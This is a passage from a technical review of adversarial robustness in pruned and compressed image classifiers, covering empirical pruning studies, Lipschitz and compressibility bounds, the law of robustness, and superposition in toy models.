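Ye and colleagues found that adversarially training a small network from scratch often fails, even when a robust network of that size exists. The smallest MNIST network in their study reached 98.25% clean accuracy with ordinary training. With adversarial training at a budget of 0.3, it scored 11.35% on both clean and attacked images. Ones make up 11.35% of the MNIST test digits, so the network was classifying every image as a one, the same collapse that Mądry and colleagues saw. When Ye and colleagues instead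 adversarially trained a network four times as wide and pruned it to the same small size, it reached 96.22% clean and 89.41% robust accuracy.

A plausible explanation for the collapse is that, early in adversarial training, most of the features a network detects are fragile, and the attacker can turn them against the correct label. A network that relies on such features does worse than one that ignores its input, so the loss pushes it towards giving the same answer for every input. A wide network has more filters with different random starting weights, which improves the chance that some respond to a pattern strong enough to survive the attack. Once training has found those filters, pruning can remove the others. Ye and colleagues give a similar account, in which larger networks converge well but small ones get stuck at saddle points, where the gradient vanishes although the loss is still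 high.

On this account, the large network helps more in finding the solution than in representing it. One of Ye and colleagues' results supports this. They trained MNIST networks from scratch with starting weights inherited from a wider network. Most collapsed, but one network of width 2 reached 97.36% clean and 90.19% robust accuracy without pruning, although that size had failed with its own random start. At widths 4 and 8, inherited starting weights gave about the same robust accuracy as pruning in two of three cases. The paper's conclusion that a small network can't be both accurate and robust when trained from scratch, even with inherited starting weights, is therefore too strong.

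Pruning had a smaller advantage on CIFAR-10. The table gives clean and robust accuracy for versions of ResNet18. Width 16 is the standard network, and width 1 has a sixteenth as many filters in each layer. The attack is PGD with a budget of 8/255.

| Width | Ordinary training | Adversarial training from scratch | Pruned from twice the width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.23% / 0.00% | 57.16% / 34.40% | 64.53% / 37.90% |
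| 2 | 87.05% / 0.00% | 71.16% / 42.45% | 73.21% / 43.14% |
| 4 | 91.93% / 0.00% | 77.35% / 44.99% | 78.12% / 45.49% |
| 8 | 93.11% / 0.00% | 77.26% / 47.28% | 81.83% / 48.00% |
| 16 | 94.80% / 0.00% | 82.71% / 49.31% | – |

Pruning added 3.5 points of robust accuracy at the smallest width but less than one point at the others. Where adversarial training works from scratch, a small network can be nearly as robust as a pruned one. Pruning improved clean accuracy more, by as much as seven points at width 1. Ye and colleagues doubled the training time of the networks trained from scratch if their loss was still falling, so a shorter schedule is unlikely to explain these gaps.

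Gradient masking is also unlikely to explain the robustness of the pruned networks. When masking disables a white-box attack, adversarial examples transferred from other networks are usually more effective than those the attack generates. In the MNIST experiments, examples transferred from uncompressed networks were less effective than those generated on the pruned networks themselves in eight of nine pairings at every source width.

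### Adding robustness after compression

All of these methods use adversarial training before or during pruning. In *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024) instead compressed networks first, then trained them on attacked images for only three epochs. The table shows clean and robust accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after filter pruning, with an attack budget of 8/255. An uncompressed network with full adversarial training reached 85.72% clean accuracy and 57.22% robust accuracy.

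| Training before pruning | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on clean images | Fine-tuned on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.68% / 0.00% | 89.74% / 0.00% | 81.98% / 56.99% |
| Adversarial | 74.95% / 35.31% | 89.31% / 3.26% | 83.18% / 57.13% |

The second row isolates the effect of the fine-tuning objective, because both fine-tuned networks have the same architecture and size and start from the same pruned weights. Fine-tuning on clean images reduced robust accuracy from 35.31% to 3.26%, while fine-tuning on attacked images raised it to 57.13%. The training before pruning hardly affected the final result. Similarly, an adversarially trained network kept 58.08% robust accuracy after rounding to 8 bits, but fell to 3.98% after fine-tuning on clean images.

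Thorsteinsson and colleagues conclude that a short adversarial fine-tuning can replace full adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 it cut the training time from about 118 minutes to 14, or to about 10 for a compressed network. This conclusion is less secure than the contrast between objectives, because their fully trained networks are a doubtful baseline. Their robust accuracy of 57% is high for a ResNet-18 trained for 20 epochs. Goldblum and colleagues measured 44.46% for theirs under PGD at the same budget, so the attack Thorsteinsson and colleagues used may have been too weak.

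The larger experiments used two of the four attacks in AutoAttack, but their baseline was poor. An adversarially trained Wide ResNet kept 19.99% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, less than half of what good adversarial training achieves, and an 8-bit network with three epochs of fine-tuning matched it at 20.77%. On CIFAR-100, full adversarial training gave 3.09%, and the pruned and fine-tuned network beat it with 11.88%. Thorsteinsson and colleagues acknowledge that the adversarial training was sub-optimal on the harder datasets. Their tables also give two different clean accuracies for the ordinary Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, 86.48% and 68.63%. A weak attack or a poor baseline could change how close the fine-tuned networks come to full adversarial training, but neither could easily produce a difference as large as that between 3% and 57% for the same pruned network.

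### How the methods compare under AutoAttack

*Adversarial Pruning* surveys 26 robust pruning methods, only nine of which had been tested with AutoAttack in their original papers. The researchers obtained working code for eleven methods and tested them with AutoAttack at a perturbation size of 8/255. Robust accuracy was about 2 to 6 points lower than the published PGD figures at similar compression. For TwinRep, it was 42.93% instead of 49.30%. The published figures were therefore too high, but the networks are still far more robust than ordinary ones, so gradient masking does not explain most of their robustness.

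The benchmark also includes deleting the smallest weights, a simple baseline that most of the original papers omitted. One version adds LAMP, a rule that sets a different pruning rate for each layer with little computation. The table gives robust accuracy for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

| Method | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest weights | 39.69% | 37.57% | 30.04% |
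| Smallest weights, with LAMP | 42.19% | 39.94% | 36.98% |
| ADMM method of Ye and colleagues | 43.68% | 42.56% | 37.21% |
| HYDRA | 43.34% | 42.45% | 38.80% |
| HARP | 45.40% | 45.69% | 45.50% |
| FlyingBird | 46.49% | 46.10% | 42.02% |

In this comparison, elaborate methods gained little, if anything, over pruning by weight size. HYDRA and the ADMM method beat the LAMP version by between 0.2 and 2.6 points, and several other methods did worse than the LAMP version. HYDRA's lead was larger in its own paper, partly because the baseline there was weaker, and its clear advantage over ADMM nearly disappeared on this network.

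The sceptical reading doesn't fit the best methods. With 99% of the weights removed, HARP was 8.5 points ahead of the LAMP version and 15.5 points ahead of the plain one. HARP learns importance scores, as HYDRA does, and also optimises how much to prune from each layer. FlyingBird optimises the amount per layer too, but it repeatedly removes the smallest weights during adversarial training and restores those with the largest gradients. Its strong results suggest that weight size is a good enough criterion when the network is trained on the robust loss and the pruning is distributed well across layers.

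The choice of fine-tuning matters most at high compression. PwoA fine-tunes the pruned network by distillation from the robust original. With 90% of the weights removed, it did as well as HARP, scoring 45.35%, but with 99% removed it fell to 28.95%. RobustBird is another test of the claim that a large network must be fully trained first. It looks for a mask early in adversarial training, then resets the remaining weights to their starting values and trains them adversarially. With 99% of the weights removed, it reached 37.08%, close to HYDRA.

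The ranking depends on the perturbation budget. When the researchers measured the smallest successful perturbation for each image, HARP was the most robust of the top three methods against small perturbations, FlyingBird in a narrow range around 8/255, and HYDRA against larger ones. A lead of a few points at the standard budget is therefore weak evidence that one method is more robust in general.

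### What robustness costs a small network

In Ye and colleagues' ResNets, the training objective affected robust accuracy more than the number of parameters did at this budget. With ordinary training, robust accuracy was 0.00% at every width, although the widest network has roughly 250 times as many weights as the narrowest. Adversarial training raised it to between 34% and 49%, and increasing the width from 1 to 16 added about 15 points. Smaller budgets could reveal effects of size that can't be seen when every network scores zero, as they did for Merkle and colleagues.

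This doesn't show whether the weakness comes from the objective or the data, because a robust loss also discourages the use of non-robust features. These results are harder to reconcile with the surplus-parameter hypothesis, because the narrow networks were fragile after ordinary training and became much more robust with no weights removed.

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy much more in small networks than in large ones. At width 16, clean accuracy fell by 12 points, from 94.80% to 82.71%. At width 1, it fell by 27 points, or by 20 when the network was pruned from a wider one. Small networks can learn to classify well or to resist attacks moderately, but they have little capacity to do both. Larger networks also lose less robust accuracy when pruned. Removing 90% of the weights with HYDRA lowered robust accuracy by 1.4 points in a Wide ResNet, but by only 0.3 points in a version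 two and a half times as wide.

Networks trained on harder tasks can lose fewer weights before their accuracy drops. On ImageNet, Sehwag and colleagues started from an adversarially trained ResNet50 with 60.2% clean accuracy and 32.0% accuracy under attack at a budget of 4/255. After HYDRA removed 95% of the weights, these figures were 47.1% and 21.4%. With 99% removed, they were 31.5% and 13.0%, whereas the CIFAR-10 networks were still fairly accurate at that level. Removing whole filters speeds up a network on ordinary hardware more than removing scattered weights does, but it also lowers accuracy more. Removing half of the filters in VGG16 reduced robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 51% to 38.0% with HYDRA, and to 34.7% when Sehwag and colleagues chose the filters by weight size.

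## Mathematical results on size, compressibility and sensitivity

Networks of the same size can differ greatly in robustness depending on whether they received robust training, so the number of weights cannot be the only factor. Another possible factor is how weight is distributed within a layer. Mathematicians have proved that a layer becomes more sensitive to worst-case perturbations when its weight is concentrated in a few neurons or directions, as it is in networks that are easy to compress. They have also proved that a network that fits noisy labels must be sensitive if it has too few parameters. Neither result implies that a large network is robust.

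### How much a network can magnify a perturbation

A network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input, limits the damage a perturbation can do. If the logit of the predicted class leads the runner-up by 3 and the constant of that lead is 12, no perturbation smaller than 3/12, or 0.25, can change the prediction. Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, state the general rule, which comes from earlier work. The prediction $\hat y$ stays the same as long as

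$$\|\delta\|_p \le \min_{k \ne \hat y} \frac{z_{\hat y}(x) - z_k(x)}{L_k}$$

where $z_k(x)$ is the logit of class $k$ and $L_k$ is the local Lipschitz constant of the gap between $\hat y$ and $k$. The rule guarantees safety inside this distance but does not say that an attack will succeed beyond it.

Finding the exact constant is computationally intractable even for very simple networks, so researchers usually bound it layer by layer. The common activation function ReLU replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones alone, so it never magnifies a change. The constant of a ReLU network is therefore at most the product of its layers' worst-case magnifications. For ten layers, this bound is about 2.6 if each layer magnifies changes by at most 1.1, and 1,024 if each magnifies them by at most 2.

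The product can greatly overestimate the network's sensitivity. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and shrinks its second to a tenth, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer can magnify a change by up to 2, so the bound is 4, but together they multiply both inputs by 0.2. Magnification accumulates only when one layer stretches the same directions as the layer before it.

A small Lipschitz constant is also weak evidence of robustness by itself. In a ReLU network without bias terms, halving the weights of one layer halves the constant, but it also halves every gap between logits, so the safe distance stays the same.

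### Concentration in neurons and singular values

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, ask what happens when a layer's total weight stays fixed but becomes more concentrated. They call a list of numbers compressible if its few largest entries account for most of its size. If we keep only the $k$ largest entries, the remainder $r$ is the share of the list's size that we lose. The list is highly compressible if $r$ is small even when $k$ is small.

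The list can be a layer's singular values. A weight matrix stretches inputs by different factors along a set of perpendicular directions, and the singular values are those factors. If most of them are close to zero, engineers can replace the matrix with a smaller low-rank version. Barsbey and colleagues call this spectral compressibility and prove that

$$\|W\|_2 \le \frac{1-r}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt h}{k}\cdot\|W\|_F$$

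The left side is the largest singular value, which is the most that the layer can magnify the Euclidean length of a change in its input. The Frobenius norm, $\|W\|_F$, measures the layer's total size. It is the square root of the sum of the layer's squared weights or, equivalently, of its squared singular values. The layer has $h$ inputs and $h$ outputs, and $r$ is the share of the sum of the singular values that lies outside the $k$ largest. The spread $\beta$ measures how unequal those $k$ values are, with the smallest equal to $1-\beta$ times the largest. For a given total size, the bound rises when fewer singular values dominate (smaller $k$), when less of the sum lies outside them (smaller $r$), or when they are more unequal (larger $\beta$).

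Two layers with four singular values each show the effect. The bound in the table uses $k=1$.

| | Singular values (1, 1, 1, 1) | Singular values (1.99, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Total size | 2.000 | 1.998 |
| Typical magnification of a random input | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Worst-case magnification | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| Upper bound from the theorem | 1.00 | 3.47 |
| Worst case after deleting the three smallest values | 1.00 | 1.99 |
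| Share of squared size that the deletion removes | 75% | 0.75% |

The layers are almost the same size and magnify a random input about equally, but an attacker who finds the right direction gets twice the magnification from the second layer. Deleting the second layer's three small values barely changes it and leaves that direction intact, while the same deletion would ruin the first layer. The second layer is therefore easier to compress and easier to attack, and compressing it does not make it less vulnerable.

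An upper bound can rise without the actual magnification rising, as the 3.47 in the table shows. Barsbey and colleagues therefore also prove a lower bound, $\sqrt{(1-hr^2)/k}\,\|W\|_F$. This bound is 1.93 for the second layer, so this degree of concentration forces the worst-case magnification to be close to its actual value.

For $l_\infty$ attacks, a layer's worst-case magnification is the largest sum of absolute weights in any one neuron. The corresponding theorem covers neuron compressibility, where a few neurons hold most of the weight:

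$$\|W\|_\infty \le \frac{1-r_\nu}{1-\beta_\nu}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h k_w} + h r_w}{k_\nu}\cdot\|W\|_F$$

Here $k_\nu$, $r_\nu$ and $\beta_\nu$ describe the list of neurons, each measured by the sum of its absolute weights. Within each neuron, $k_w$ is the number of dominant weights and $r_w$ is the remainder, measured by Euclidean length. Concentration among neurons raises the bound, as before, but concentration within a neuron lowers it, because it reduces $k_w$, which is in the numerator.

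A layer of four neurons with four inputs each, in which all 16 weights are 0.5, has a total size of 2 and a worst-case $l_\infty$ magnification of 2. A pruned layer of the same total size could have four weights of 1 and twelve zeros. Its worst-case magnification is 4 if the four remaining weights all belong to one neuron, and 1 if each neuron keeps one of them. The first arrangement is therefore four times as sensitive as the second, although both remove three quarters of the weights.

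Barsbey and colleagues get a bound for the whole network by multiplying the layers' bounds together and correcting for how well the sensitive directions of neighbouring layers line up. For two-class classification with the logistic loss, the average loss under attack is then at most the clean loss plus the product of the perturbation budget, the network's bound and the size of the final layer's weights.

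### Training networks to be compressible

The theorems hold however the concentration arises, so Barsbey and colleagues produced it in several ways. Nuclear norm regularisation adds the sum of the singular values to the training loss. Group lasso adds the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the neurons' weight vectors, which pushes whole neurons towards zero. Low-rank factorisation builds each layer as a product of two thin matrices. In the simplest networks, they also reset the layers to a fixed total size at every training step, so that training could change only how that total was distributed.

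Robust accuracy fell as compressibility increased, both in these small networks and in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. The ResNet18 was trained with a penalty on the ratio between two measures of the filters' sizes instead of group lasso, because simply shrinking all the weights does not lower this ratio. Robustness was tested with AutoPGD, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, using an $l_\infty$ budget of 2/255 and an $l_2$ budget of 0.125, because larger budgets leave ordinary networks with almost no accuracy. Square Attack and the full AutoAttack gave the same pattern. However, the mildest neuron penalties made the ResNet18 slightly more robust, so greater compressibility does not always reduce robustness.

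Barsbey and colleagues measured the effect in pretrained transformers by fine-tuning a vision transformer (ViT) on CIFAR-10 and a Swin Transformer on SVHN with increasingly strong group lasso. Each cell gives clean and robust accuracy.

| Strength of the penalty | ViT, CIFAR-10 | Swin, SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% / 38.3% | 88.9% / 38.4% |
| 0.005 | 92.1% / 36.9% | 88.7% / 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 89.3% / 21.9% | 88.0% / 32.6% |
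| 0.05 | 87.3% / 12.3% | 88.1% / 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.9% / 11.1% | 87.5% / 8.3% |

The Swin Transformer lost 30 points of robust accuracy but only 1.4 points of clean accuracy. A general decline in the network's quality can't explain a gap that large.

A penalty might still make a network fragile in some other way, for example by changing which features it learns. Barsbey and colleagues looked for the proposed mechanism directly by comparing a hundred attacks on two CIFAR-10 networks with one hidden layer. The perturbations were spread across all 20 leading singular directions in the ordinary network but concentrated on a few in the compressible one. They also caused a larger change in the compressible network's hidden-layer activations, relative to the clean image's activations. In one example, PGD settled on the strongest direction within six steps. An attack that uses only the network's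 outputs took about 200 steps but also found the sensitive directions.

Universal perturbations are a sharper test, because a single pattern should work on many images if the weakness is a direction built into the layer. Barsbey and colleagues made fully connected networks more fragile in two ways, by increasing compressibility at a fixed total size and by increasing total size without any sparsity penalty. Both changes lowered accuracy under ordinary attacks, but only the first also made the networks vulnerable to universal perturbations. The theory predicts this contrast, which is hard to explain as a side effect of training with a penalty. The universal attack was based on FGSM, so a stronger one might reveal some weakness in the larger-weight networks too.

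Adversarial training at the standard budget of 8/255 raised robust accuracy at every level of compressibility, but the more compressible networks remained less robust. The weakness also carried over to a new task when Barsbey and colleagues trained a compressible ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, froze it, and trained only a new final layer on CIFAR-10. The resulting classifier was less robust than one built on a less compressible network.

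### Pruned copies and the limits of the bound

Most of these experiments compare networks that are compressible but not yet compressed. To test pruning itself, Barsbey and colleagues adversarially trained two ResNet18s on CIFAR-10, one with a sparsity penalty and one without, then removed increasing shares of their filters. The penalised network kept its clean and robust accuracy much better as pruning increased, but it never exceeded the unpruned accuracy of the other network. Engineers therefore have to choose between a network that is more robust before pruning and one that keeps its robustness better under heavy pruning.

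Robust accuracy fell much faster than clean accuracy as the pruning ratio rose, even when fine-tuning after pruning included attacked images.

Two changes inspired by the theorems helped. One removes filters from each layer until it reaches a chosen remainder $r$, instead of removing the same share from every layer. During training, the other penalises differences in size among the largest 5% of filters, which reduces the spread $\beta$. Barsbey and colleagues also found that two existing methods for structured robust pruning limit the layers' magnification more than adversarial training alone can explain.

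The theory's main limitation, which Barsbey and colleagues acknowledge, is that it bounds the global Lipschitz constant. That constant covers every possible input, including ones that look nothing like an image, whereas an attacker can only change a real image slightly. On a two-class version of MNIST, the bound was about ten times larger than the actual increase in loss under attack. The two were still strongly correlated across networks (0.947), and networks with a high global bound also tended to be sensitive near real test images. But these were small networks that differed only in rank.

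The theory also assumes that the total size of the weights is fixed, but practical compression often shrinks them. Standard group lasso both shrinks the weights and concentrates them. At very low strengths, it slightly raised the ResNet18's robust accuracy, presumably because the weights shrank. At higher strengths, the growing concentration outweighed this benefit. The theory also does not cover quantization, which changes the precision of the weights more than their distribution.

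### Results that favour sparsity

Balda, Behboodi and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Risk Bounds for Neural Networks through Sparsity based Compression*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that approximately sparse weights improve robustness. They measure the effective number of weights in a neuron as

$$s_1 = \frac{\big(\sum_i \sqrt{|w_i|}\big)^2}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

which is 4 for four equal weights and 1 for a single nonzero weight. The effective number of neurons in a layer, $s_2$, is the sum of all the neurons' absolute weights divided by the largest neuron's. For a network with $D$ layers and $m$ training images, they prove that with high probability

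$$R_{\text{test}} \le R_{\text{train}}(\gamma) + \tilde O\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{D}{m}}\cdot\frac{1+\gamma/2-\epsilon}{\gamma/2-2\epsilon}\cdot\sum_{j=1}^{D}\sqrt{s_1^j s_2^j}\Big)$$

where $R_{\text{test}}$ is the error rate of a compressed version of the network on new images under $l_\infty$ attacks with budget $\epsilon$. $R_{\text{train}}(\gamma)$ is the share of training images on which the original network's correct logit leads by no more than $\gamma$ under attack, and $\epsilon$ must be less than $\gamma/4$. The symbol $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms.

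The theorem is about whether robustness on the training images carries over to new ones. If the network already fails on nearly all attacked training images, as an ordinarily trained network usually does, the first term is close to 1 and sparsity cannot help. The second term is also large in practice. For a three-layer network and the 60,000 MNIST training images, it exceeds 1 once $\sqrt{s_1 s_2}$ averages about 50, even without the hidden factors and the margin factor. A bound above 1 gives no information, because an error rate is never higher than 1.

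The conflict between Balda and colleagues and Barsbey and colleagues mostly disappears once we compare what each theorem holds fixed. Concentration among neurons raises a layer's worst-case $l_\infty$ magnification, but Balda and colleagues first rescale every layer so that this magnification is 1. If concentration doubles a layer's magnification, the rescaling halves the layer's weights and therefore the logit gaps. More training images then fall short of the required lead, which raises $R_{\text{train}}(\gamma)$. Concentration in a few neurons can therefore help robustness carry over to new images while making it harder to achieve on the training images.

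Balda and colleagues switched from ordinary to adversarial training halfway through their MNIST experiment, and the effective numbers of weights and neurons then fell. Adversarial training could have caused this sparsity, so the result does not show that sparsity made the network robust. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) explains how adversarial training can produce sparsity in linear networks. Under the $l_\infty$ norm, it penalises the sum of the absolute values of their weights, and such penalties are known to drive many weights to zero.

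Wang and colleagues (journal version 2022) claim more directly that sparser weights make networks more robust. Their theorem bounds the local Lipschitz constant by a product of the norms of the layers' weights. They then set $p = 0$ in those norms, so that each norm counts nonzero weights, and conclude that this count controls robustness. But the theorem requires $1/p + 1/q = 1$ with $q$ equal to 1 or 2, so $p$ can only be $\infty$ or 2, not 0. They also interpret the bound to mean that weights closer to zero give more robustness, but they ignore that smaller weights also shrink the gaps between logits.

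Their experiments prune both individual weights and whole filters or channels, with adversarial training before and after pruning. On CIFAR-10, only 4 of 31 pruned networks had higher robust accuracy than the original, by at most 0.52 points. Results were better on Tiny-ImageNet, where a ResNet18 with 90% of its individual weights removed reached 17.26% robust accuracy, compared with 14.43% for the original, and had slightly higher clean accuracy. The pruned networks had extra training, so pruning may not account for all of the improvement. The results support the modest claim that robustly trained networks can lose many weights without becoming much less robust, which the robust pruning methods also show.

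### Why the kind of sparsity matters

Guo and colleagues studied individual weights in linear classifiers under $l_\infty$ attacks, the case in which the neuron theorem also predicts a benefit. Barsbey and colleagues tested that prediction by adding a penalty on the absolute size of individual weights. The penalty offset some of the damage from concentration among neurons under $l_\infty$ attacks, but none of the damage from spectral concentration under $l_2$ attacks.

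Even pruning individual weights can reduce robustness if it removes too many. Barsbey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Feng and colleagues in which moderate sparsity made networks more robust, but excessive sparsity made the weight matrices ill-conditioned and the networks fragile again. An ill-conditioned matrix has a large condition number, which is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. The condition number is 1 for the layer with four equal values and 19.9 for the concentrated one. Removing scattered weights may leave a layer barely responding to some input directions while it still responds strongly to others, so the layer can become ill-conditioned even if it keeps all its neurons.

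According to Barsbey and colleagues, *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints* (Savostianova, Zangrando and colleagues, 2023) shows that low-rank layers can raise the local Lipschitz constant. Low rank need not have this effect. A layer with singular values (1, 1, 0, 0) has half the rank of one with (1, 1, 1, 1), but the same worst-case magnification. The constraints in the paper's title help prevent such an increase, because a matrix with nearly orthonormal columns has singular values close to 1.

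These results show that sparsity can help or harm robustness, depending on its form and amount. Setting individual weights to zero across many neurons can reduce sensitivity to $l_\infty$ attacks, up to a point. When a few neurons or singular values dominate a layer, its worst-case sensitivity increases unless the layer's total size falls enough to compensate. Structured pruning and low-rank approximation work best on these concentrated layers, which are also the ones an attacker would prefer.

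### The law of robustness

The expectation of Mądry and colleagues that robust classification takes extra capacity has a mathematical counterpart. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a network can fit noisy data smoothly only if it has many more parameters than fitting alone requires. Suppose there are $n$ training examples with $d$ input values each, and a network with $p$ parameters fits them more closely than the noise in the labels should allow. Then, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, its Lipschitz constant satisfies

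$$\text{Lip}(f) \ge \frac{\Delta}{2^9\sqrt c}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p\log(60WJ/\Delta)+\log(4/\alpha)}}$$

in the form that *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) restates. $\Delta$ is how far the mean squared training error lies below the noise level, and $c$ depends on the distribution of the inputs. $W$ limits the size of the parameters and $J$ limits how strongly the output responds to a change in them. Apart from the logarithms, the smallest possible constant grows like $\sqrt{nd/p}$. About $n$ parameters can be enough to fit $n$ examples, but keeping the constant low takes about $nd$.

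The proof works by counting functions. Label noise is unrelated to the inputs, so a fixed smooth function can match it only by chance. For a function with Lipschitz constant $L$, the probability of a good enough match is roughly $\exp(-\Delta^2 nd/(10^4 cL^2))$, which shrinks as the function becomes smoother. A network with more parameters can represent more functions, so it is more likely that one of them matches. If the number of parameters $p$ is small, the network can represent too few smooth functions for a match to be likely, so it can fit the noise only with a steep function.

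The theorem depends on several assumptions. The labels must contain real noise, so that the input does not fully determine the correct answer, and the network must fit part of it. The examples must be independent. The inputs must also satisfy isoperimetry, which means that every smooth function is nearly constant over most of the data:

$$\Pr\big(|f(x)-\mathbb E f(x)| \ge t\big) \le 2\exp\Big(-\frac{dt^2}{2cL^2}\Big)$$

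With $L = c = 1$ and the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, such a function would differ from its average by 0.1 or more on at most 4 inputs in 10 million. A Gaussian distribution has this property, and the theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions. Real photographs may not have it, at least when $d$ is the number of pixel values, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the law to data without this property, and *Four Extensions* covers further cases, such as networks with several outputs and examples that depend on one another.

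For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is about 154 million, far more than the 11.2 million parameters of a ResNet18. Removing 90% of the weights multiplies $\sqrt{nd/p}$ by about 3.2. If the pruned network still fits the noise, the law therefore implies a higher minimum sensitivity, whereas the surplus-parameter hypothesis predicts that pruning reduces sensitivity.

The law is useful for showing how the floor changes with size, but its constants are too loose to give an informative floor for a particular image classifier. The theorem requires $n\Delta^2 \ge 9^4\log(8/\alpha)$. With 50,000 images and $\alpha = 0.05$, $\Delta$ must be at least 0.82. $\Delta$ cannot exceed the variance of the noise, which is at most 1, so the labels would have to be almost random. Even then, with $c = 1$, the floor for the pruned ResNet18 would be below 0.02.

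More parameters lower this floor, but the theorem does not guarantee that training will reach it. A huge network can still be as steep as its weights allow, and the ResNets that Ye and colleagues trained in the ordinary way gained no measurable robustness when widened. Large size can therefore be necessary for robustness without being sufficient. It is not always necessary, because the law applies only to networks that fit the noise. On Nakkiran's dataset with wrong labels, stopping training early kept the network from fitting the noise and made it robust without adding parameters.

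Each kind of theorem gives a possible explanation for why Merkle and colleagues' networks, when pruned 16-fold, kept their clean accuracy but lost more than half of their robust accuracy. Pruning and retraining may have concentrated the layers' weight in fewer directions, or the network's output may have had to change more sharply around awkward training examples to fit them with fewer weights. Experimenters could begin to separate these explanations by measuring each layer's singular values before and after pruning, and by repeating the experiment with different known shares of wrong labels. If concentration is the main cause, robust accuracy should track the largest singular values regardless of the share of wrong labels. If the main cause is fitting noise, and the pruned network still fits the wrong labels, pruning should reduce robust accuracy more as that share rises.

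## Whether vulnerability comes from packing many features into few neurons

Compression may also make a network more fragile by leaving it fewer neurons to store its features. A layer can represent more features than it has neurons, but the features then interfere with one another. This suggests a rival to the explanation based on non-robust features in the data, namely that vulnerability depends on how a network stores its features, whichever ones it uses. Small constructed networks do become vulnerable this way, but there is much less evidence that ordinary image classifiers do.

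### Three features in two dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a feature as a property of the input, such as the presence of a dog's snout, that a layer represents as a direction in the space of its activations. A layer with $m$ neurons can have at most $m$ directions at right angles to one another. If it represents more than $m$ features, some of their directions must overlap, and the features are in superposition.

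Suppose that a layer stores three features with values $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ as the vector $h = f_1w_1 + f_2w_2 + f_3w_3$, where each $w_i$ has length 1. The next layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of $h$ with that feature's direction. With three neurons, the directions can be perpendicular and each readout returns exactly its own feature. With two neurons, the most even arrangement places the directions 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two is then $-\tfrac12$, so the first readout is

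$$w_1\cdot h = f_1 - \tfrac12 f_2 - \tfrac12 f_3$$

An attacker who can change every feature by at most $\epsilon$ raises the first and lowers the other two. The readout moves by $\epsilon + \tfrac12\epsilon + \tfrac12\epsilon = 2\epsilon$, twice as far as it could with three neurons.

This arrangement causes little error during training because features are usually sparse, meaning that most are absent from any given input. If only the second feature is present, with a value of 1, the three readouts are −½, 1 and −½. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero and recovers the input perfectly. Errors arise when features occur together. If each feature is independently present in 5% of inputs, any given pair occurs together in only 0.25%. But an attacker can produce combinations that almost never appear in the training data. Elhage and colleagues point out that more data may not help, because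 superposition can be the best solution even with unlimited sparse data.

The example generalises to $n$ features in $m$ neurons. The table of all dot products between directions, $W^\top W$, has $n$ ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to $n$. At most $m$ of them are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least $n^2/m$, and this sum equals the sum of all the squared dot products. Dividing by $n$ gives

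$$\frac1n\sum_{i}\sum_{j}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2 \;\ge\; \frac nm$$

An attacker with an $l_2$ budget of $\epsilon$ can move readout $i$ by $\epsilon$ times the square root of its inner sum, so for $n$ features in $m$ neurons the root-mean-square shift across features is at least $\epsilon\sqrt{n/m}$. This bound is $2.24\epsilon$ for 100 features in 20 neurons and $3.16\epsilon$ for 100 features in 10 neurons. Packing the same features into fewer neurons should therefore make a network more vulnerable.

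The calculation assumes that the network keeps every feature at full strength and that the attacker can change each one directly. But someone attacking an image classifier changes pixels, and a small change to them may not move the features freely. Gorton and Lewis (2025) answer in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that interference accumulates across layers. A slight disturbance in one layer activates unwanted features, which the attacker can use to disturb the next layer further.

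### Tests in toy models

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of sparse features and then reconstruct it:

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

They varied how sparse the features were, because a network stores more features when they are sparser. They attacked each network with $l_2$ perturbations of up to a tenth of the average input's length. When the features were very sparse, gradient descent often failed to find attacks because the ReLUs were switched off about 99% of the time, a problem called gradient masking. They therefore calculated the best attack on each feature from the weights and used the most damaging one.

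Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and that it closely followed the number of features per dimension, which they measured as $\|W\|_F^2/m$. Vulnerability here means reconstruction error under attack, because these networks do not classify anything. The team was hesitant to say how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice. Adversarial training reduced superposition but eliminated it only when the attacks reached 80% of the input's length.

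Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 features, 20 hidden units and 30 levels of sparsity. Using the calculated attacks, they found a correlation of about 0.99 between features per dimension and vulnerability. For their main results, they used a one-step gradient attack with a little added noise, which avoids the switched-off ReLUs. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where the network arranged its features in opposite pairs.

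Networks trained on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs were more robust and stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks at the same sparsity. In one comparison, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one. Some robust networks resisted attack better than their level of superposition predicted, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

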